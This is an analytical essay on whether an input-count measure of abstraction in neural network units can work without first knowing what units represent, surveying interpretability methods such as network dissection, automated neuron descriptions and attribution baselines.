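Premise 2 could mean that a unit's content determines its role, or that nobody can discover the role without discovering the content first. The objection needs the second, stronger claim, which does not follow from the first. For example, whether a banknote is forged depends on who printed it, yet a cashier can often spot a forgery from the feel of the paper without learning who the printer was.

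That claim is false for some roles. We can tell that U is a trigger unit by checking that each of its inputs is enough to activate it, without knowing what any of them detects. We can also identify some kinds of invariance without knowing what a unit detects. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, developed a method for finding which changes to an image leave a unit's response the same. In the early layers of VGG-19, an image classifier, they found that some units have almost perfect phase invariance, meaning that their response to a pattern of light and dark stripes stays the same when the stripes shift sideways. The responses of other units changed little under small, smooth distortions of the image.

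Sometimes people know a unit's role before the unit has any content. *TI-POOLING* (2016) describes a method in which designers choose transformations that should not affect the network's decision, make several transformed copies of each picture, and pool the features computed from them. The pooled features ignore the chosen transformations by design, whatever patterns the network learns.

Clancy also thinks that structure can reveal a unit's role. In the forum question *Can we isolate neurons that recognize features*, Clancy guesses that units representing features respond more linearly to their inputs than units that rearrange data, but notes the complication that units that merely pass a signal along would be nearly linear too.

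U is harder, because a researcher who compared the weights of its detectors might notice that the medium one is an enlarged copy of the small one and conclude that U ignores size. That conclusion would be wrong with the fixed camera, even though the weights are the same. The researcher could then check whether pictures with small, medium and large prints tend to have different training labels. If they do, size matters to the task, and grouping becomes the more likely interpretation. This check uses information from outside the network's wiring, but it doesn't require knowing that the patterns are paw prints.

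Both readings of U assume that its three patterns share something a person would recognise, which may not be true. MIT's *Deep neural networks don't see the world the way we do* describes a study in which researchers had networks generate images and sounds that the networks responded to in the same way as to a natural example, such as a picture of a bear. People could not recognise most of them. U's three patterns might likewise share neither a shape nor a category anyone has a word for. A researcher could then show that U responds to them in the same way, but it would be unclear whether U was ignoring a difference or grouping by it.

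Premise 2 is most convincing for framing signals. Whether the pixels of the whole face should count towards the nose detector depends on what the unit represents, a nose or the middle of a face. A sudden jump in the input count might reveal a framing signal, but the count would jump in the same way if the unit represented something larger.

### What the measure could add

Premise 4 is false as it stands. It implies that a complete and correct list of what the units represent would make the measure unnecessary, but such a list doesn't always show which of two units is more abstract. Suppose the list for a network includes "dog", "mammal", "large paw print" and "red traffic light". We can rank "mammal" above "dog", because every dog is a mammal and not every mammal is a dog. But we can't rank "large paw print" and "red traffic light" this way, because neither includes the other. The same goes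 for the face unit and the brightness unit.

The count can also distinguish between units with the same content, which a list of contents can't do. In the digit network, two units might both represent the digit 7, one depending on 60 pixels and the other on 600. But it would be odd to call the second unit ten times as abstract when both represent the same thing. Here the count adds information about how the network recognises a 7, but little about how abstract a 7 is.

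A defender of the objection could weaken premise 4 to the claim that the measure adds nothing where people can already rank the contents by their meaning. This is more plausible, but it covers only pairs such as "dog" and "mammal". A researcher would still need those pairs to test the measure before trusting it on units whose contents have no obvious order.

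## How far the content of a single unit can be known

In 2023 the objection's third premise, that researchers do not know the contents of units in advance, was close to true. That year OpenAI had a language model describe the neurons of an older one. Cammarata, who started the project, recalls that about 1.7% of them were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. In the small model it studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

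By late 2026, Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, had reported that most neurons in much larger models have one main function. Whether this refutes the premise depends on how people decide what a unit represents and how exact that description has to be.

### Looking at what activates a unit

The simplest way to label a unit is to run the network on a large collection of inputs, sort them by how strongly they activate the unit, and look at the top few. If these are all pictures of clocks, the unit gets the label "clock". Often, though, the top inputs have no obvious subject in common. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts two examples from the image classifier ResNet-50. One unit responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. The label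 "round dial with marks on it" would fit the clock faces and combination locks but not the birds.

Erhan's method adjusts a picture until it activates a unit as much as possible. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that such a picture does not represent what the unit usually responds to. The result depends on the starting picture, the exact quantity being maximised and the random seed. For one unit, three runs with slightly different settings produced cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. The pictures also look unnatural, which makes it easy for viewers to find the concepts they expect. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, adds that the extra rules needed to keep the picture natural-looking can introduce patterns of their own.

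The picture that activates a unit most can be misleading even when the procedure for finding it works perfectly. For the brightness unit, that picture is completely white. Someone who saw only that picture might think the unit detects blank paper, although it is active for nearly every picture.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) report in *Local vs Distributed Representations* that earlier experiments found natural pictures more useful to people than synthetic ones for studying what a unit responds to. But the examples that activate a unit most strongly are still a small and extreme sample. Cammarata describes a neuron in a language model whose strongest activations concern the *Titanic*, while its weaker ones involve other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period, so the neuron's label depends on how many of the weaker activations one reads.

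The label also depends on the collection of texts examined. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the apparent meaning of a neuron in BERT, an early language model, changed with the dataset they used to examine it. Suppose a neuron responds to any list of surnames. The texts that activate it most would be team sheets in a collection of sports reports and lists of defendants in a collection of court records. Two researchers, each using one of these collections, could both read their examples correctly and find a consistent pattern, yet report different content.

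inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found a related effect in mixture-of-experts models, where a component called a router sends each piece of text to only a few of many blocks of neurons. The neurons in these blocks looked unusually selective, but only when measured on the text that the router had sent them. In two such models, sorting the same text with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent tidiness in those two models therefore came from the sorting of the text.

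Dataset dependence matters most to people who want to predict how a model will behave in new situations. Such prediction was one of the original reasons for interpretability research, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. A label that fits one collection of text may fail on the unusual inputs that safety researchers worry about.

### Matching units to a list of concepts

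Network dissection uses a calculation, instead of a person looking at pictures, to identify what a unit responds to. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues applied it to VGG-16, an image network they had trained to sort pictures into 365 kinds of scene, such as "airfield" and "ski resort". Their units were convolutional filters. A filter performs the same calculation at every position in a picture, so its output is a map of where in the picture it is active.

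The method has four steps. It first sets a threshold for each unit so that the unit exceeds it at 1% of all positions in all test pictures. It then marks the regions above the threshold. A separate, already trained network marks the regions that show each of 1,825 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours. Finally, for every unit and every concept, the method calculates how well the two sets of regions overlap:

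IoU = P(concept present and unit active) / P(concept present or unit active)

IoU stands for "intersection over union", and the probabilities are shares of all positions. The score is 1 if the two regions coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Each unit gets the label of its highest-scoring concept, and Bau and colleagues left out matches that scored below 0.04.

The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 classes of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Units two layers earlier matched only 28 classes of object but slightly more parts (25). One unit in the last layer matched airplanes, although airplanes did not appear in any training label. That unit alone could pick out airliners and warplanes in a different collection of pictures with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

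Freiesleben is unimpressed by the overlap scores. The best examples in the original 2017 version of the method reached only about 30%, and the 4% cutoff was not explained. In ResNet, the network with the most matches, only a small fraction of units passed the cutoff for any concept, while as many as 37 units matched "airplane".

Some of the low scores follow from the formula. Every unit is active at 1% of positions by design. If sky covered 30% of all positions, a unit active only on sky could score at most 1/30, or 3.3%, which is below the cutoff. A concept that covered 0.03% of positions would also miss the cutoff, because it could fill only a small part of the area where the unit is active. A low score may therefore mean that the label is wrong, or only that the concept covers much more or much less than 1% of positions.

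The airplane unit's score was 9.0%. If airplanes cover no more than 1% of all positions, which is likely because only five of the 365 scene categories concern aviation, then at most about a sixth of the positions where this unit is most active show an airplane. Some of the mismatch comes from blur, because the method stretches the unit's coarse map to the size of the picture. The rest of the mismatch means that "airplane" only partly describes what activates the unit, even though the label predicts the unit's behaviour well enough to build a fairly accurate classifier.

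Räz raises two problems that better scores would not solve. The method can only find concepts on its list, so the best match may still be a poor one. A region of a picture also has more than one description. Räz suggests that where we see a plane, the network may detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars. If the two always occur together in the test pictures, they have the same overlap with the unit.

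For Freiesleben, even a perfect overlap would meet only one of two conditions for a unit to represent a concept. The unit must be active when the concept is present, and removing or altering the unit must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. Bau and colleagues tested removal by forcing chosen units to output zero. When they removed the four units that mattered most to "ski resort", the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top twenty lowered it to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy over all 365 scene categories barely changed.

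These effects are larger than the average loss of around 8% that Freiesleben quotes from an earlier study. The four units were labelled snow, mountains, houses and trees, which makes sense for a ski resort. But the researchers chose the units by their effect on the scene, not by their labels, so the test doesn't show that removing the "snow" unit removes the network's ability to use snow. They came closer to showing this kind of link in a network that generates pictures of churches, where removing twenty units labelled "tree" erased more than half of the tree area and left other objects intact. That result meets both of Freiesleben's conditions reasonably well, but for a group of twenty units rather than one.

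### Scoring interpretability without naming anything

Researchers can measure how interpretable a unit is without interpreting it. In psychologists' experiments, a participant sees one set of pictures that activate a unit strongly and another set that activate it weakly, then decides which of two new pictures belongs with the strong set. The choice is easy if the unit responds to something a person can recognise.

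Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with a program that estimates how similar two pictures would look to a person. For each of the two new pictures, the program calculates its average similarity to the strong set minus its average similarity to the weak set. Call this difference Δ₊ for the picture that really does activate the unit strongly and Δ₋ for the other one. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

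p = σ(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and α is a constant that adjusts the program's confidence. If the two differences are equal, p is 0.5, the same as guessing. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 such choices.

The program's scores agree well with people's, with a correlation of 0.80 across 767 units that people had already judged. Chance variation in the human scores would have limited even a perfect measure to about 0.82. The researchers then used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks, and recruited 236 people to judge them. As predicted, people did best on the easy units and worst on the hard ones.

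Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 image networks. They estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and networks that classified pictures more accurately tended to have less interpretable units. The study left out units whose output never changes, since they have no behaviour to understand.

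These scores don't identify what a unit represents. A unit for teapots and a unit for dogs can both score 0.99, and the dog unit would get the same score whether it represented dogs or "dog, or horse in bad light". Zimmermann and colleagues mention textual descriptions only as future work. A high score doesn't indicate abstraction either. In a network they followed through training, the average score peaked at about 0.93 after the first of 100 passes through the data, probably because the units then detected colours and simple shapes that people recognise at once.

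The score does help to test premise 3, because it shows where looking at examples is likely to succeed. But it uses only pictures from the two extremes of a unit's activity, so it reveals little about the *Titanic* neuron's steam engines. Colin and colleagues also identified a possible semantic bias in this kind of experiment. This could happen if people matched pictures by the objects they show instead of the visual detail that activates the unit.

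Experiments with 560 participants compared 80 neurons in ResNet-50 with learned units that each combine many neurons in a layer. People found the learned units easier to interpret, especially in the deepest layers, where one would look for the most abstract content. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a similar disadvantage for single neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier. How much anyone can know about a unit's content therefore depends partly on which units they choose.

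### Having a language model write and test a description

Language models can describe units without a fixed list of concepts. According to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), most later work builds on OpenAI's 2023 project to label all the neurons of GPT-2 XL. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reproduces a version of the procedure in which a model receives the five texts that activate a unit most, with the unit's activation next to each word or word piece, and writes a short description of what the texts have in common.

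Testing a description of a unit is harder than writing one. It is safer to test whether the description predicts what the unit does than to compare it with a person's description. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) argues that many units have no single correct description. Some respond to several things, and others to graphical patterns that are hard to put into words. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also allows that a network may use concepts that people don't.

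In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire had AI agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model, and write descriptions of those neurons. They then gave the descriptions to other models in three tests. In the first, a model used the description to judge whether a neuron would be active somewhere in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is lenient because vague descriptions can pass it. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, the description "American states" would still separate most passages about Colorado from random ones.

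In a second, more demanding test, Tigges and colleagues had a model read a neuron's description and guess the neuron's activation at each point in a text, then replaced the real activations with the guesses. Switching a neuron off makes the neuron's own model predict less well, and the guesses repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The result bears directly on Freiesleben's demand for evidence about function, because guesses based on the description could replace much of what the neuron does. It applies to strong activations, though, where the researchers found that neurons have most of their influence.

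In the third test, a model used the description to write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion words and word pieces. This is Erhan's method with the description as an added step, and it shares the weakness that a text can activate a neuron very strongly without being typical of what activates it.

### The 2026 case for readable neurons

Cammarata's essay of October 2026 makes the broadest claim. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "neuron poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, another open language model, about 90% of poles had one main function, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These figures count poles rather than neurons, so a neuron that represents one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as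 two poles with one main function each, although it is one unit with two contents.

Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing. In smaller samples that considered only strong activations, the share that did not mix things arbitrarily was closer to 97%. The contrast with the 1.7% of 2023 is large, but it does not measure progress because the models, tools and standards all changed.

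The essay also offers an explanation for units that appear to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata retrained the image classifier in which people had found the famous examples, keeping the size and data the same but using later improvements to network design. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, while 99–100% of those in the new version's last layer were easy to interpret. In language models, Cammarata finds that neurons often add related meanings during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron would probably call it polysemantic.

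The essay had a mixed reception. *Media Monitor*, a digest of an MIT Technology Review article (2026), reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' internals. Hilton's figure does not necessarily contradict the 90%, because knowing what each part stands for is much less than knowing how billions of connections combine those parts into an answer.

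inneratom-ai tested a different Goodfire claim, that a model needs only its most active neurons at any moment. In 23 open models, larger ones did need a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons for each piece of text and the largest about 286,000. The planned test of the 90% figure has yet to appear, but these results show how many descriptions one would have to combine to explain a single step of a large model.

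Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, used a different method and reached a more limited conclusion. An active neuron in a language model adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to a running total that later layers use. Shone and Dunlap examined what this contribution means for the model's output instead of relying only on the texts that activate the neuron. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving the neurons' contributions to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its contribution kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

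The 1% is a share of cases, not of neurons, and it counts only concepts contributed at once. A neuron could therefore contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another without adding to that figure. Still, looking at contributions removes some apparent polysemanticity, as with the "John" neuron, whose content is easy to miss from its inputs alone.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) put these readings to practical use in a companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They selected neurons by what activated them and what they contributed, then used those neurons to detect harmful text without training a detector. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They could hardly have done this well if the neuron labels were mostly wrong. The trained classifiers'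 advantage suggests that the neuron labels, or the single neurons themselves, leave out part of what makes a text harmful.

### Whether the contents are known precisely enough

Premise 3 is no longer true in general. For many neurons in current language models, researchers can get a description that predicts strong activations before they calculate any input count, and agents can produce such descriptions in large numbers. The premise holds best for weak activations, for inputs unlike those used to write the description, and for the minority of units that researchers still cannot describe this way.

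But a description that predicts a unit's activity well is not enough for Clancy's measure. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata now thinks that the famous unit for cat faces and car fronts responds to a V shape that both contain. If that is what activates the unit, it could represent the V shape itself, which would make it an ordinary pattern detector on Clancy's account. Or it could represent "cat or car" and use the V to recognise either one, which would make it a trigger unit that groups two kinds of object. A description that mentioned cats, cars and the V would predict the unit's activity equally well in both cases, but the correct measure of its abstraction would differ.

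The same happens with framing signals. The descriptions "nose" and "middle of a face" would both distinguish the pictures that most activate a nose detector from random ones, although they imply different input counts. To tell which description fits, a researcher would have to compare the detector's responses to noses without faces and faces with the nose covered. Current tests of descriptions measure accuracy over a broad range of inputs, so these few unusual pictures have little effect on the result.

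Agreeing on what a unit represents does not always settle its input count. The "do it yourself" neuron responds to a single short word in some texts and to a three-word phrase in others. Even if everyone agrees that it represents the same thing in both, its input count is three times as high for the phrase.

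## Averaging the count over training examples

Clancy's first reply to the objection is a one-sentence suggestion that researchers could ignore the effect of invariance units by averaging the number of inputs or outputs that a unit depends on over multiple training examples. Clancy gives no formula and offers the idea among some "foggy thoughts", so anyone who wants to test it has to work out the details.

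The most natural reconstruction keeps Clancy's rule of counting only while the unit is active. Let s be the set of training examples that activate the unit, and let n(x) be the number of inputs that helped to activate it on example x. The averaged count is then

n̄ = (1/|s|) Σ n(x)

where the sum runs over the examples in s. If it ran over all training examples instead, with a zero for each one that leaves the unit inactive, the result would be n̄ multiplied by the unit's generality. A rare unit would then get a low score just for being rare.

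For unit U, counting all the wiring gives 83 pixels, while a picture with one paw print gives 9, 25 or 49, depending on the print's size. If the three sizes are equally common, the average is 83/3, or about 27.7 pixels. U's score then falls from 664:1 to about 221:1, the average of its detectors' scores. That score is probably what Clancy wanted for a unit that only ignores size.

All of this can be computed without knowing that U responds to paw prints. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used a similar procedure to find out how much of a picture a unit uses. From a collection of 200,000 pictures, they took the ones that activated a unit most. They covered a patch of 11 by 11 pixels at about 5,000 positions in each picture and recorded how much the unit's activation changed, which produced a map of influence for each picture. They then lined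 up the maps, averaged them and measured the region that mattered. In the deepest layer they measured, this region was about 72 pixels wide on average, although the network's design would have allowed 195. In the first layer, it was 17.8 pixels wide out of a possible 19.

However, Zhou and colleagues averaged the maps before measuring, whereas Clancy seems to mean counting first and then averaging the counts. For U the order makes a large difference. Each of the three patches influences U in a third of the active pictures, so all three appear in the averaged map. Counting the pixels in that map gives 83 again, unless the threshold of influence is high enough to exclude the patches.

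### What the average leaves out

If the camera is always at the same height, so that U groups domestic cats, leopards and lions, the averaged count is still 27.7, although on Clancy's account U should now be more abstract than its detectors. An average can never exceed the largest number in it, so as long as only one detector is active at a time, no trigger unit can score higher than its highest-scoring detector. A unit for mammals, for example, could score no higher than the highest-scoring of its detectors for single species.

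Averaging therefore treats every trigger unit as if it ignored a difference. By Clancy's own standard, the resulting score is right for units that do ignore one but too low for units that group. A researcher would have to tell the two kinds apart to know which scores to trust, and averaging was supposed to make that unnecessary. If Buckner is right that ignoring size is itself a kind of abstraction, the score is too low for both kinds.

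Averaging also does little for the other cases behind the objection, though Clancy offers it only for invariance. The nose detector depends on 225 pixels without a framing signal and 3,600 with one. If the signal contributes in a tenth of the pictures that activate the detector, the average is 562.5, which is too high for a nose and too low for the middle of a face. Averaging doesn't determine whether to count a unit's inputs or its outputs, or which units to measure as a group.

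Averaging also makes the score depend on how common each alternative is. Suppose 80% of the prints are small, 15% medium and 5% large. U's averaged count is then

0.80 × 9 + 0.15 × 25 + 0.05 × 49 = 13.4

This is less than half the earlier figure, although the network's weights have not changed. The ranking of units by abstraction can also change. A detector that always depends on 20 pixels would rank as less abstract than U on the first set of pictures and more abstract on the second.

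A larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but only for the collection of pictures it was drawn from. With equal frequencies, the standard error of U's average falls from about 1.6 pixels for 100 active pictures to 0.16 for 10,000. Clancy could answer that the training set is the right collection because it shaped the network. That would give each network a single score, but two networks with identical weights could still get different scores if they had learned from different pictures.

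Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found a related effect in language models. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of internal connections that can perform a task largely on their own. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, so that after A B C D … A B C the model gives D. The same search found larger circuits for words and word pieces that were rare in the training text than for common ones. Yet further tests gave no reliable sign that the models copied rare items differently. Connections found at one frequency level also helped at the others, and in every model but the smallest, a core of connections shared by most frequency levels kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The study counted connections for a whole task rather than one unit's inputs, but it shows that a count can grow as examples get rarer while the computation stays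 the same.

Averages also misrepresent polysemantic units. Suppose a unit responds to cat legs, using 100 pixels, and to cars, using 400. If the two are equally common, its average count is 250, which describes neither. A unit that always uses 250 pixels would get the same score. Clancy intended the input count for units with a single, definite content, so this unit is arguably outside its scope, but a researcher would have to discover that it has two contents before excluding it. Listing the counts would reveal two clusters, at 100 and 400. But U's counts also form clusters, at 9, 25 and 49, so clusters alone don't show that a unit responds to unrelated things.

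### How much depends on the settings

To compute the average, a researcher has to choose a threshold for when the unit is active, an attribution method and a sample of examples. Suppose U's activation is 0.3 for a small print, 0.6 for a medium one and 0.9 for a large one, all equally common. With a threshold of zero, the average count is 27.7. A threshold of 0.5 excludes the small prints and raises the average to 37, and a threshold of 0.8 leaves only the large prints, for an average of 49. Using only the pictures that activate a unit most, as Zhou and colleagues did, has the same effect as a very high threshold.

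Many attribution methods also need a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists common choices, including all zeros, the average input, an example from the training data and a blurred copy of the picture. One widely used method, integrated gradients, changes the baseline into the picture in small steps. It averages each pixel's gradient over these steps and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change.

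The choice of baseline alone can change the count. For example, a made-up unit takes a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, with a weight of 1 on each of the 16 edge pixels and −1 on each of the 9 in the middle, so a picture of a white ring with a black centre activates it strongly. With an all-black baseline, only the ring pixels differ from the picture, so only they get credit and the count is 16. With an all-white baseline, only the centre pixels differ and the count is 9. With a mid-grey baseline, every pixel differs and the count is 25.

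Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, propose looking for the baseline on the network's decision boundary, where a classifier is undecided. For a single unit, the natural equivalent is a picture that brings the unit just to its activity threshold. This narrows the choice of baseline but doesn't determine it. With a threshold of zero, an all-black patch and a patch with a white centre and a ring at 9/16 of full brightness are both on the ring detector's boundary. The first gives a count of 16 and the second a count of 25.

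The baseline matters in real networks too. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a test on 500 pictures that scored how well attribution methods find the pixels that matter to the image classifier ResNet-18. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. The paper's own method varied much less, from 0.314 to 0.345. Using a method like this could reduce the problem, although similar scores don't guarantee that it picks the same number of pixels with each baseline.

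Attribution methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, so a result means little unless researchers report those assumptions with it.

For trigger units, the right method may depend on the unit's role. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that remove signals from a normal run of the network with methods that restore signals to a run on an altered input. Its argument is about circuits but also applies to U. Suppose a picture contains both a small and a medium print. Removing only one detector's signal leaves U active, because the other is enough, so testing each signal separately gives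 a count of zero. A search that permanently drops each unnecessary signal will drop the first one it tests and keep the second, giving a count of 9 or 25. Starting from a picture without prints and restoring one signal at a time identifies both, giving a count of 34.

A corner detector has the opposite problem. It activates only when both of its edges are present, so restoring one at a time does nothing, while removing either one switches it off. Choosing the right procedure would require knowing how the unit combines its inputs. Chen and colleagues run both procedures instead and combine the results, which would give the full count for either unit.

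Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much such choices matter when researchers look for circuits in language models. They computed the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small, an older model, on individual inputs. The standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean, and it often exceeded the mean when they used a fast approximation based on gradients. When they repeated the search on new random samples from the same data, two circuits shared on average 56% of the connections that appeared in either.

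Changing the method had a larger effect. Méloux and colleagues compared seven combinations of settings on a task in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has to complete a sentence with a later year than the one given. Five of the resulting circuits had the same 20% error rate but contained between 10 and 23 connections. Sizes varied less for a task about matching verbs to nouns, from 16 to 25 connections. Averaging over more examples would reduce the random variation, but the methods would still differ in which connections they count.

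### Averaging the pictures instead

Neuroscientists have long used a different average to study what activates a cell. They show an animal random patterns, record when a neuron fires, and average the patterns that came just before. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, in *Spike-triggered neural characterization* (2006), write this spike-triggered average as

A = (1/N) Σ s(tₙ)

where N is the number of times the neuron fired and s(tₙ) is the pattern shown just before the nth time. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) applies the technique to artificial networks, where one can average the inputs that activate a unit.

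The technique works well for a unit that adds up weighted inputs and then applies something like ReLU. When such a unit is active, pixels with positive weights tend to be brighter than usual and pixels with negative weights darker, while the rest average out. If the inputs are random patterns that favour no direction, such as white noise, the average picture is then proportional to the unit's weights. Training pictures don't meet that condition, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. If a unit reads a single pixel, the average of the training pictures that activate it will also show bright pixels around that one, although they don't affect the unit. The averaged input count can avoid this error, because an attribution method can follow the network's actual connections.

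Invariance causes a more serious failure. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) describes a simulation with 120,000 random patterns. For a roughly linear unit, the average correlated at 0.990 with the true weights. For a unit that responded equally to a pattern and its negative (light and dark swapped), the correlation was only 0.061 because the patterns and their negatives cancelled out. The paper warns that this failure can "masquerade as absence of selectivity". A method that examined how the activating patterns varied, instead of their average, recovered the weights with a correlation of 0.989.

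Rust, Schwartz and colleagues (2005), in *Spatiotemporal Elements of Macaque V1 Receptive Fields*, explain that the average also fails for complex cells in a monkey's visual cortex, which respond to a pattern and its negative alike. For one such cell, they found only a weak average, but the analysis of variation revealed seven patterns that excited the cell and seven that suppressed it.

For U, the average picture would show three faint paw prints, although each original picture had only one. If the three sizes appeared in the same place instead of in separate patches, they would merge into a smudge. Schwartz and colleagues note that, in general, when a neuron combines several filters, the average is a mixture that need not match any of them.

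Averaging the counts is safer in one respect than averaging the influences before counting, because counts are never negative and so can't cancel each other out. Luo and colleagues met the problem of cancellation when they analysed networks with random weights. The average gradient of every pixel was zero, so they used the variance of the gradients instead.

In *Inference of nonlinear receptive field subunits with spike-triggered clustering*, Shah, Brackbill and colleagues (2020) reduced the blur by sorting the patterns that made a neuron fire into clusters and averaging within each cluster, so that each average could represent a separate input to the neuron. With a single cluster, the result was essentially the ordinary spike-triggered average. They chose the number of clusters that best predicted responses not used to fit the model. For one type of cell in the monkey retina, the best number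 was usually four to six, fewer than the cell's real inputs, so each cluster probably combined several of them.

One could also average the input count within each cluster. This would give 100 and 400 for the polysemantic unit, instead of 250, and 9, 25 and 49 for U, whether U ignores size or groups animals.

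## Working out a unit's role from partial clues

In a second reply to the objection, Clancy argues that researchers don't need to know the full content of every unit before they measure abstraction. They can work out roles one at a time from several kinds of evidence, check the results against each other, and use those roles to work out the rest. Clancy compares this to solving a sudoku, where each digit narrows the choices for the remaining squares. If the method works, the objection's second premise is false, because researchers could discover a unit's role without first discovering its content.

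### Three measurements of structure

Clancy proposes three measurements of how each unit's direct inputs relate to its output in a trained and pruned network.

The first clue is which of the unit's inputs are active together. A program would run the training set through the network and record every example that activates the unit. On each example, an input counts as significant if the earlier unit that supplies it is also active. Values that come straight from the network's own input always count. If the unit is active on T examples and an input is significant on C of them, the input's frequency is C/T. A clustering method then groups the inputs that tend to be active on the same examples.

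The program would also use each input's average value and weight to estimate how strongly that input drives the unit. Finally, it would compare how often the unit is active with how often its inputs are active on average.

The corner detector needs two edges, each present in 10% of pictures, and is active in 1%. Each edge is present in 100% of the pictures where the detector is active, but neither is enough to activate it alone. U is active in 6% of pictures, three times as often as each of its paw-print detectors. Each of these is active in a third of the pictures where U is active, and is enough to activate U alone. A unit that helps to track a ball may be active all the time, along with its inputs.

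With two options for the first measurement, two for the second and three for the third, there are twelve combinations, of which Clancy keeps four. The reason is easiest to see in an extreme case, where inputs are active either always together or never together, and each is either enough alone or not:

- If they are active together and each is enough, the unit is active exactly as often as they are.
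- If they are active separately and each is enough, the unit is active more often than they are.
- If they are active together and none is enough, the unit is active as often as they are or less often.
- If they are active separately and none is enough, the unit is never active.

Clancy calls a unit a detector if it has weak inputs that are active together and it is active less often than they are. A trigger unit has strong inputs that are active separately. Units with weak inputs active separately, or strong inputs active together, are active as often as their inputs, and Clancy calls these continuous units.

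Clancy stresses that real units will often fall between these extremes. Suppose a unit has ten inputs, each active in 20% of pictures independently of the others, and becomes active when at least three of them are. It is active in about 32% of pictures, more often than any of its inputs, as a trigger unit would be. But no single input can activate it, which is typical of a detector. If the threshold were four inputs, the unit would be active in only 12% of pictures and would look like a detector on both measurements.

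These measurements also depend partly on content. Clancy concedes that what a unit represents affects which activations should count as significant. A weak activation may be noise in a unit that signals whether a corner is present, but in a unit that tracks a ball's position it may mean that the ball is on the left. Clancy's frequency comparison also assumes that someone has already separated any unrelated contents. If a unit is active in 2% of pictures because of cat legs and in another 3% because of cars, its total of 5% makes it look like a trigger unit for a single content.

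### Whether later units distinguish the contexts

Clancy suggests separating such contents by looking at what later units do with the unit's output. In the cat-leg example, a researcher would first use clustering to find the two groups of inputs, one active for legs and the other for cars, and then test whether the unit's output influences each later unit when each group is responsible. A later unit for cats might use the signal only when units for a cat's face and tail are also active, while a unit for traffic might use it only in street scenes. In that case the unit has two contents, and the network separates them by context. If the same later units use the signal whichever group produced it, Clancy assumes that the unit has one content.

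Checking what a unit affects downstream can help identify its role. The contexts of Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron, for example, look unrelated until one examines what it contributes to the output. This check could also distinguish the cat-leg unit from U, which clusters of input counts could not do. It would not show whether U ignores size or groups animals, because later units could treat U's output the same way in both cases.

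Clancy identifies two difficulties. Influence is a matter of degree, and another input with a negative weight may cancel it in some contexts. The network may also distinguish the contexts only several layers later. Clancy hopes this is rare, because the search grows quickly with each additional layer. If every unit feeds a hundred others, there are 10,000 routes to check after two layers and a million after three.

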